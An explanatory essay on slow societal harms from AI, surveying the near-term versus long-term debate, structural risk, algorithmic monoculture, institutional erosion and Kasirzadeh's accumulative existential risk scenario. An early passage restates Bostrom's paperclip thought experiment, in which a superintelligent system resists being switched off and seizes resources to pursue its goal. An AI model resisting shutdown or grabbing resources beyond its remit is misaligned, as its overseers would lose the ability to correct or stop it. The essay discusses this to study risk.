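# Slow societal harms from AI: between present-day bias and long-term alignment risk

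## How AI harms came to be sorted into near-term and long-term

Researchers usually sort the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. Near-term harms come from systems already in use, and include biased decisions and loss of privacy. Long-term risks come from AI much more capable than today's, above all the risk that it escapes human control. Some possible harms fit neither group well. Over years or decades, AI could weaken courts, newspapers or universities, or reduce people's trust in them and in one another, without any single step looking serious. This process can be called *slow erosion*. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate category of harm or only a slower form of harms they already study, and the disagreement is hard to understand without knowing the older division into two groups.

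A biased lending model is an example of a near-term harm. Suppose a bank trains a model on its old lending records and uses it to score new applicants. If loan officers once turned down people from certain districts more often than their finances warranted, the model will reproduce the pattern, and the bank will keep refusing loans to people who would have repaid them. An auditor can find this by comparing applicants with similar finances. The bank can in principle name the people it wrongly refused, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. This example is invented, but there are similar real cases. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* points to racial bias in parole-rating algorithms.

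The other end is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous the example of an operator who tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system would make no more paperclips if someone switched it off, and it could make more with more material, so resisting its operators and seizing resources both serve its goal. This could end very badly even if the system has no hostility to people. Nobody can audit such a system in advance, because nobody has built one, and if the argument is right, there may be no second attempt at building one safely.

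The paperclip case is a problem of *alignment*, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". Alignment risk is the risk that a capable system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen even if people survive.

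Discussing erosion requires two more terms. An *institution* is a lasting set of roles and rules that organises a social task, such as a court, a university or the press. It outlives its staff, as a court does when its judges retire. It can also fail while its staff and building remain, for instance if litigants stop believing that rulings follow the evidence. *Social cohesion* means the ties, mutual trust and willingness to cooperate that hold a society together.

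### The two camps

The camps first quarrelled over which problems deserved attention. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that talk of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, quoted her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and listed some of those problems: automated race and gender bias, excessive violence from military robots, and injuries from self-driving cars and medical machines. Some on the other side replied that the stakes of superintelligence dwarf all of these.

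In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities. One worked on immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other on later, less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as unconnected. They argued that people concerned about the long term should follow present work, because today's research directions and policies could change how advanced AI turns out, and that people working on present problems could use the long-term community's forecasting.

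Baum calls the camps presentists and futurists. Presentists prefer practical work on AI that people can build now or soon. Baum found two different motives among the futurists, according to GCRI's summary of a paper he published in 2018. Some want to build advanced AI as an intellectual achievement, while others have an ethical concern for the long-term future and believe that advanced AI could change it greatly. "Long-term" therefore covered enthusiasts for the technology as well as people who feared it.

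The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 brought the dispute to a much larger audience. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An editorial in *Nature* soon told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and according to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* ran an article equally dismissive of existential risk a week later. There have also been attempts to reconcile the two sides. *Bridging the gap* questions whether the divide is real and looks for AI policies on which both communities could work together, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated everyday harms can themselves become existential. Some critics would drop the dispute between near-term and long-term concerns altogether.

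### Four scales under two words

Writers have used "near-term" and "long-term" to sort AI issues by more than time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found four scales in other writers' definitions: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects on society lie (impacts), how well anyone understands the problem (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity). Each is a spectrum with no obvious dividing line. Some definitions use one scale for "near-term" and another for "long-term". Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to AI policy, defined near-term issues by time, as those society already faces, and long-term issues by capability, as those that come with much more advanced AI.

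Many cases do not fit the two-way sort as neatly as the loan model and the paperclip machine, which happen to sit at opposite ends of all four scales. If a bank used the same loan model for forty years, families who could not borrow would not buy houses, and their children would inherit less. The AI is ordinary, but the effect is distant and perhaps irreversible, and its size is uncertain. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise this possibility for algorithmic injustice in general. They raise a similar one for privacy, where AI products that use a lot of data may already be changing norms about personal information.

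"Near-term" AI could remain in use for decades. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, notes that the B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and that the United States plans to fly it through the 2050s. If engineers fit one with current algorithms and nobody replaces them, those algorithms will still be flying in thirty years. There is a precedent for keeping old military technology this long, as a 2016 report found some American nuclear weapon systems still running on floppy disks of 1970s design. "Long-term" AI could also arrive early, since some estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Baum collected put human-level AI quite soon.

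Mixing the scales has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superintelligent AI was not a threat, because experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case for worry had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read it, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the danger today, which a survey about dates could not settle.

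Much of the hostility between the near-term and long-term camps may come from a tension between certainty and extremity. A researcher who wants to work on the largest possible harms has to accept speculation, while one who insists on solid evidence will tend to choose harms that have already happened. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once said that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, which was that nobody had set foot there yet and so nobody could work on the problem productively. His objection is about what people can know and do, and it would apply however soon advanced AI arrived. Moral views also cut across the two camps. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about certainty and scale.

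Slow erosion sits in an unusual position on these four scales. The AI involved may be ordinary, the effects build up over decades, the evidence is partial, and the eventual size of the harm is unknown. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus most of their own research on roughly this area, the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term AI, because others had neglected it. At least one expert in the 2025 survey shared the concern, answering that the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate.

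Baum responded to this neglect by naming a middle period. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as anything in between. He hypothesizes that some such period matters to both camps, but admits that it might be a "dead zone", too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. The results were mixed, according to GCRI's summary. Governance institutions last a long time, so rules from the early years may still be in force when long-term AI arrives. Military and security bodies already pay attention to long-term AI and will probably stay active in the field throughout. But in 2020 Baum could not tell whether efforts at collective action would continue into the long term, or whether companies would have financial reasons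 to build the precursors of human-level AI.

The University of Cambridge piece argues on practical grounds for looking five to fifteen years ahead. It invokes the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young, and that by the time they are apparent it is often too late to change them. Work on present harms tends to react to failures that have already made headlines, while work on human-level AI is too abstract to give much guidance for decisions now. Slow erosion would be hard to address even with this compromise, since its effects become apparent late almost by definition. Many unrelated things will also go wrong in the next fifteen years, so grouping harms by date doesn't show what caused them.

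### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sorted risks by cause. Analysts already distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically. Both categories focus attention on the person whose action most directly caused the harm, such as a careless engineer or someone who misused the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, in which technology changes the incentives and conditions under which people act. Harm can then follow even if every system works as designed and nobody intends harm.

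Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a historical example, which they acknowledge is contested, to illustrate how a technology can contribute to harm while working as intended. On one interpretation of the First World War, interlocking railway schedules forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to spread a war that many participants entered defensively. An AI counterpart concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. Better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the fighting itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this scenario is, but it shows that harm can be extreme even when the AI behind it is nowhere near superintelligent.

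Structural conditions also shape AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but so might liability law and a competent regulator, which a structural analysis would consider. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such accidents to avalanches, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set off the slide.

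Structural risk is a wider idea than slow societal harm. It includes slow harms, such as the gradual loss of privacy as data become cheaper to collect and sell, but also a nuclear war that starts within hours. There is some doubt about whether it is a category at all. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which Whittlestone collaborated, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, there is no fixed list of structural risks, and one can ask how much structural causes matter in a given case but not what share of existential risk is structural. Misinformation is one of the post's examples with mixed causes. Language models make it cheaper to produce, which gives people with bad intentions more reason to produce it, and the public then finds it harder to trust what it reads and to respond together to a crisis.

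### How deep the divide runs

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure whether the two-way sort affects who works with whom, and not only how people talk about AI harms. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They cut these to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then a language model that judged titles and abstracts. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They classified authors the same way and mapped the co-authorships of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set.

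Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, but this figure does not describe the research community as a whole. They also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who make up 51.0% of the network. Among the remaining specialists, random pairing would keep about half of collaborations within one field because the two groups are similar in size, so 83.1% does indicate that specialists cluster.

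The same pattern appears more weakly in the distances between researchers. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random on the same network. But the share is even lower for ethics–ethics pairs, at 15.0%, and at seven steps the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also consider the link between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths across it. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, which suggests that most of the concentration is a feature of co-authorship networks in general.

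The keywords also matter. The safety list includes words as broad as "testing" and "validation", while the ethics list includes misinformation, political polarization and economic displacement, so a paper on slow societal harms would tend to count as ethics whatever its author intended. Co-authorship is also only one form of contact, since people can read and cite colleagues they never write with.

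*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from present harms, which a gap between research communities does not establish. The three preregistered survey experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant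 they would be.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not significant after correction for multiple tests. One result gives some support to the charge that existential warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just missing the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, a change well within chance. Participants remained more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and about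 the likelihood of those harms, than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics. Participants read only five headlines in one sitting and could rate both dangers high on separate scales, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

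The experiments also show that the sorting is unsettled. Hoes and Gilardi count job losses among the immediate risks, while Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had put wide-scale job loss among the longer-term issues. Because the experiments used only two categories of risk, they could not test whether either kind of headline draws attention away from gradual damage to institutions or trust.

### Four tests for a separate category

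Treating slow erosion as a new category would add another vocabulary and another set of specialists, and perhaps another gap of the kind that Roytburg and Miller measured. Four tests help to decide whether the category is useful enough to justify these drawbacks.

To count as a separate category, slow societal harms should have their own mechanism. Biased lending works through skewed records, and the paperclip case through a goal that nobody intended. Slow erosion would have to work in some other way, for example through many uses of AI that are each reasonable but together leave a court or a newsroom less able to do its job. If every instance turned out to be a set of ordinary bias cases or deliberate disinformation campaigns, the existing categories would be enough.

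Slow societal harms should require their own method of detection. An auditor can examine a lending model in isolation, and safety researchers can test a single system with hostile prompts. Neither method would detect a fall in public trust over fifteen years. To do that, researchers would have to measure the same society repeatedly and find a comparison that separates the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Without such a comparison, a claim of slow erosion might be true but of little use to researchers.

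Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky behaviour, changing that behaviour in a coordinated way is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. They also want to involve historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. This remedy would count in favour of a separate category only if existing work on making models fairer and better aligned would not also stop the erosion.

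The last test, unity, may be the hardest to pass. Falling trust in the news, loneliness among people who spend their evenings with a chatbot, and a tax office whose staff no longer understand its software could all come on slowly, but that alone doesn't make them one category. They would also need a common cause, or a tendency to make one another worse, so that knowing about one helped to predict another. The point that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes about structure also applies to gradualness. If gradualness is only a way of looking at any harm, it can't determine which harms belong in the category.

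## The view that slow erosion is a societal harm in its own right

A society can become worse to live in for decades without coming near collapse. Suppose a country's courts gradually stop giving reasons that litigants can follow. Judges still hold trials and issue rulings on time, but people who lose a case cannot tell whether the law or an error decided it, and people who have never been to court can no longer count on a fair hearing if they need one. That is a serious loss even if nothing worse follows. Several legal scholars and policy writers worry about slow erosion for this reason, and their argument does not depend on predicting catastrophe.

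### An interest that everyone shares

This view depends on a distinction drawn in *Beyond the individual* (2021) by Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop the wrong man, he suffers individual harm. If the system makes the same mistake with many people of colour, the sum of their injuries is collective harm. But people whom the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. Smuha treats this as a distinct kind of harm, even where individuals and groups suffer as well.

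Her other examples concern elections and government offices. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters according to their psychology. Those voters had a complaint about their data, but if such targeting changes an election result, it affects everyone who lives under the winner. An official who uses an AI system to assess welfare claims may lack the knowledge to judge whether its output is lawful, and a long backlog leaves little time to check. A wrong output may harm the claimant, and the public also loses an official who can answer for the decision.

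According to Smuha, European law relies largely on individuals to bring complaints, and they have to show that a practice infringed their own rights or caused them demonstrable harm. She gives several reasons why people may never complain. They often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and would struggle to prove it if they did (the knowledge gap problem). The harm may also be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem). And people may consent to a practice because they benefit from it, as when they trade personal data for a free service, even though some of the consequences fall on others who didn't consent (the egocentrism problem).

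Societal harm also tends to appear long after people start using a system, and to come from repeated use more than from any one incident. Responsibility is spread across the developers of different components, the staff of the organisation that uses the system, and the many other organisations that use it. Smuha thinks individual rights can still help. In the Dutch Urgenda case of 2019, campaigners used human rights law to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. But such cases typically require proof of individual harm, so she looks to environmental law for remedies that don't require it.

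Smuha's account does not fit slow erosion perfectly, because it requires harm to be wrongful. Erosion may result from many decisions that were each reasonable, which makes it unclear who did wrong. Smuha notes a similar difficulty: it is hard to make people feel responsible for damage that only their combined actions cause. She also thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to reduce AI's societal harms to a single concern. Her cases all involve delay and accumulation, but they lack the shared cause that would make slow erosion a unified category.

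### Ten employers and one screening model

Societal harm can grow even when nobody's conduct gets worse. Suppose ten employers each use a different program to screen job applications. Each program wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and the programs make their errors independently. A qualified woman who applies to all ten employers has a 0.2¹⁰ chance of being rejected by all of them, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers switch to the same program, with the same error rate, she gets the same result from each of them, so her chance of being rejected by all ten rises to 20%.

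Each employer still turns away one qualified applicant in five. If a million qualified people apply to all ten employers, they receive two million wrongful rejections in total, whether the employers use independent programs or share one. With independent programs, each person is wrongly rejected twice on average, and almost everyone gets an interview somewhere. The shared program rejects the same 200,000 people at all ten employers, so they get no interviews, while the other 800,000 get ten each.

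This can also happen gradually. Suppose the employers move to the common program one at a time, and no employer's own decisions become less accurate. Once two of them share it, a qualified applicant's chance of failing everywhere is five times what it was, and each further switch multiplies it by five. About one qualified applicant in 16,000 fails everywhere when five employers share the program, one in 125 when eight do, one in 25 when nine do, and one in five when ten do.

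An auditor who examined one employer would find the same error rate before and after the switch, and might find no bias either. If the program misreads unusual page layouts, the people it wrongly rejects may share no characteristic that discrimination law protects. An applicant rejected by ten employers cannot see that the same program's judgement was behind every rejection, which is Smuha's knowledge gap again. The effect is worse if the program is biased. Suppose it marks people down for career breaks, which mothers take more often than other applicants. A mother could once have escaped one employer's prejudice by applying to another, but now she faces the same prejudice wherever she applies. Bias in one model then becomes a problem for the whole labour market. Everyone who may need a job, including people the program currently favours, has an interest in a market where one mistaken judgement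 does not settle their prospects.

Researchers call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*, after farmland planted with a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed mathematically that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall by converging on one algorithm, even if it is the more accurate choice for any one firm alone. Each firm may therefore have a good reason to switch. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), used the term *outcome homogenisation* for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their experiments on fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably increased this homogenisation, so employers can produce some of the effect without buying identical programs.

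Monoculture may be more harmful in some settings than in others. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study, suggests that the success of uniform AI guidance in research depends partly on whether scientists can break a problem into separate parts. The hiring example also exaggerates the contrast, because human recruiters went to similar universities and share many prejudices, so their decisions were never independent. And a shared program might be more accurate than the ones it replaced. If it halved the error rate to 10%, the employers would make a million fewer wrongful rejections, but 100,000 qualified people would still get no interview. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it matters to spread mistakes across different people, and on how similar the recruiters' mistakes were before.

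### What institutions need from the people in them

In the hiring example, the employers remain competent, but *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) describes damage inside the organisations themselves. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hartzog told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recounts it in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, that they had planned a more hopeful article, as a follow-up to an earlier piece arguing that deepfakes mostly worsen existing problems and so create an opportunity to repair them. While writing, they decided that the threat was far more serious than they had thought.

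Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the norms and values that govern a whole field, such as law or medicine, and "organisation" for the courts and hospitals that put them into practice. An institution needs a purpose, and people inside and outside it have to believe in that purpose and in the institution's competence. It needs roles within a hierarchy of authority, so that someone can answer for each decision. It also needs expertise, which people develop by working alongside those who already have it, and enough autonomy to resist outside pressure. It has to adapt, too. The March of Dimes, for example, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature births after the polio vaccine succeeded.

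Hartzog and Silbey base their argument against AI on its *affordances*, the properties of an object that suggest how to use it. The shape of a coffee mug, for example, suggests lifting it to your mouth. They argue that the affordances of AI systems encourage people to hand over tasks, defer to automated answers and do without one another, and that this behavior harms the institutions those people belong to.

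In Hartzog and Silbey's account, expertise is the first thing to erode. When an AI system does a task well, the staff who used to do it lose practice, and experienced employees have fewer occasions to pass on what they know. When the system does the task badly, staff spend their time looking for its errors, and the public suffers from the ones they miss. The systems also depend on existing data, which may be a poor guide when circumstances change. As evidence, Hartzog and Silbey cite early research on skill loss, including a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI. The survey relies on individuals' descriptions of themselves, so it does not establish that any institution has lost expertise.

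The article illustrates the damage to decisions with an imaginary tax case. A woman learns that she owes $100,000 in back taxes and that the government will put a lien on her home. When she objects, officials tell her that a new AI system found the debt. They don't know exactly how, but they assume that the system is thorough and makes no calculation errors. She gets no reasons that she could dispute, and she can't tell whether the system would treat a similar taxpayer the same way. The officials also lose a chance to notice when a rule works badly and press for a change, because they no longer apply it themselves.

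Hartzog and Silbey add that a machine cannot show moral courage, since it has nothing to lose. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error. Petrov's case strongly supports keeping a person in charge of an automated system, but it is a weaker argument against having the system, since he was supervising one when he made his decision.

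The last charge is that AI isolates people. Those who consult it have fewer of the awkward conversations in which colleagues learn from each other and come to share a purpose, and a chatbot that flatters them may leave them less able to tolerate disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the colleague who receives it. In that survey, 54% of recipients came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These figures suggest that careless use of AI damages respect between colleagues, which is not quite the same as isolating them.

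These effects could make one another worse. An agency with fewer experts is less able to challenge an automated decision, and staff who rarely talk are slower to discover that they share the same doubts. Hartzog and Silbey apply the argument to universities, journalism and civic life as well as law. If they are right, these cases share a mechanism, and slow erosion is closer to a single category than in Smuha's account.

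### Good output and lost judgement

In *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, Šucha (2026) argues that an institution could lose much of its expertise and still look healthy. In Šucha's view, a ministry or a court consists largely of accumulated judgement, such as knowing which argument will persuade a particular minister or which line in a budget hides a problem. Little of this is written down, and people learn it over years, often in junior posts.

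Šucha describes how AI could erode this judgement. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. If fewer people can produce the same output, managers come under pressure to cut posts, and they start with junior staff, whose output AI matches most easily. Briefings still arrive on time, so every performance measure looks good. Years later, few people remain who could tell when a confident, well-presented briefing is wrong.

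Nobody inside an institution has much reason to stop this erosion. A manager who automates a team meets a budget target, and no one's job is to ask whether the office could still function without the system in five years. Regulators may miss the problem because the European Union's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, while Šucha expects the damage to come from dozens of unremarkable systems used across the same institution. Airlines had a similar problem with automation and now make sure pilots keep flying by hand.

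Similar arguments appear in other recent work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) distinguishes the masking of capability, in which plausible AI output seems to replace human work, from the later erosion of the skills behind that work. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) adds that institutions may come to define a practice by its most visible output. Hospitals, for example, are adopting AI scribes to write medical records. If writing up a case also helped doctors think about it, a hospital that cared only about the finished record would not notice that this thinking had stopped, and might no longer count the missing judgement as a loss.

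The British trial supports only the beginning of Šucha's path. It found time savings, which do not show that managers will cut junior posts or that judgement will fail if they do. His claim that erosion produces no visible signal is also hard to refute, because good performance figures can't count against it. But Šucha does propose periodically testing what staff can still do without the system. If their unaided work stayed as good as before, his prediction would be wrong.

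In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider want people to stop fighting about Terminator scenarios and consider what AI may do to freedom of thought. Losing that freedom would be an extreme case of the problems Smuha sees with individual complaints. Someone who gradually let an AI system form her opinions would have no particular event to complain about, and might be content. Yet her fellow citizens have an interest in living among people who think for themselves, especially when they vote. It is hard to say when influence becomes a loss of freedom, because teachers, newspapers and friends also shape what people think.

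### Whether AI or bad management is to blame

Much of this damage could instead come from badly run institutions adopting AI badly. Hartzog and Silbey call the US Department of Government Efficiency a textbook example of what AI does to institutions. By their account, it used AI to watch government employees and to combine federal data that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy. But its leaders also set out to automate as much of government as they could and ignored the experts who worked there. They might have done similar damage with ordinary software, so the example doesn't show how much of the damage was due to AI rather than the people who used it.

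Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them, but they maintain that AI would do substantial damage even in the best possible deployment. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports their view that AI mostly does this damage while working exactly as intended. Hartzog and Silbey also consider a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would let bureaucracies use AI if humans remained clearly accountable, staff could verify that the systems worked, and the systems did not undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. They reply that such safeguards weaken wherever people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly, and that nobody can resist tempting shortcuts forever.

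This reply is plausible, but it concerns incentives as much as design. If safeguards fail because an office lacks time and money, an office with plenty of both might keep them, and AI would do it less harm. To support their stronger claim, Hartzog and Silbey would need to compare well-run and badly run organisations that use the same tools, and they do not. One of their footnotes describes law schools and other institutions that resisted by building free public collections of legal materials when legal database companies offered universities a discount if their law schools trained students on the companies' products.

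Their definition of AI is also very wide. It covers facial recognition and content moderation as well as chatbots, though facial recognition systems don't flatter anyone or write careless reports. Marcus, who admires the article, wanted "generative" in its title because he thinks the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for AI tools designed for a particular institution. If such tools did little harm, the fault would lie mainly with general-purpose systems and the decision to put them everywhere.

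Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he suspects that they are comparing it with institutions as they ought to work, and he wants more attention to cases where AI might repair existing faults. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, cites Perlman's example of someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help.

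Horwitz finds this objection somewhat beside the point, because the article's main strength is that it treats institutions as social processes rather than producers of output. But he has his own doubt about the cause, because he thinks respect for roles and hierarchy was already weak before generative AI arrived. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. His example is from 2020, when *New York Times* reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and, in his telling, the publisher gave in to them.

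AI can still do a great deal of damage by speeding up an existing decline, so this comparison does not defeat the case against it. But it does mean researchers need to measure how much faster institutions decline with AI than without it. Horwitz suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are in effect asking for precaution because the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible, while Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how hard it is to replace lost expertise. Šucha thinks an institution can lose in a single budget cycle what took it decades to build. If it could recover within a few years by hiring and training junior staff again, the argument for precaution would be much weaker.

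## The view that accumulated social harms could end in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that harms from ordinary AI could build up until civilisation collapses for good, without anyone building a superintelligent machine. Smuha, Hartzog and Silbey would count the decline of courts or universities as a serious harm even if society carried on around them.

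She calls the usual view the *decisive hypothesis*, in which superintelligent AI causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event, as in the paperclip example. She contrasts it with the *accumulative hypothesis*, in which smaller and less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

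The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind are what researchers usually call ethical or social risks, such as manipulation, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and began warning about existential risk, said in 2023 that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that worry Gebru could be early steps towards the outcome Hinton fears.

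Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total does not. The idea of a slow existential risk is older. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that in 2002 Bostrom described a "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values over a long time. Kasirzadeh adds a mechanism in which social harms from AI weaken several systems at once and a trigger then makes them collapse together.

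### From a small fault to a threshold

She divides the path to collapse into four stages, using a method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another.

The process begins with a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model or corrupted data that several models share. The disturbance then spreads through connected systems. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses across a financial market, and the failure of one power station can spread through a whole grid.

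Next, the effects compound. One AI system may take another's mistake as its input and build further mistakes on it. An effect may also reinforce its own cause. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government watches its citizens more closely, meets resistance and responds with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. In the last stage, the whole system reaches a threshold at which a small push changes it abruptly. She compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

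Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military because trouble in any one of them can spread to the others. For instance, automation may widen inequality if most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. Governments would then have to deal with the consequences while AI-generated propaganda changes what their voters believe.

The argument depends most heavily on there being a threshold for collapse. Institutions could instead decline smoothly, or settle at a lower level. Society would then be worse off without collapsing, which is the kind of loss that concerns Smuha. Engineers can estimate the load at which a power line will fail, but nobody has found a comparable point for trust in courts or newspapers. Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to later work.

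### The perfect storm of 2040

She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for five groups of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

It is 2040, and AI assistants and networked devices are part of almost everything people do. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from someone they trust is genuine. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, and others use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

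Democracies have adopted forms of surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves in case someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Privacy breaches are routine, and AI systems single people out for scrutiny in discriminatory ways.

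Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together, while failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh says that recovery from this point would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

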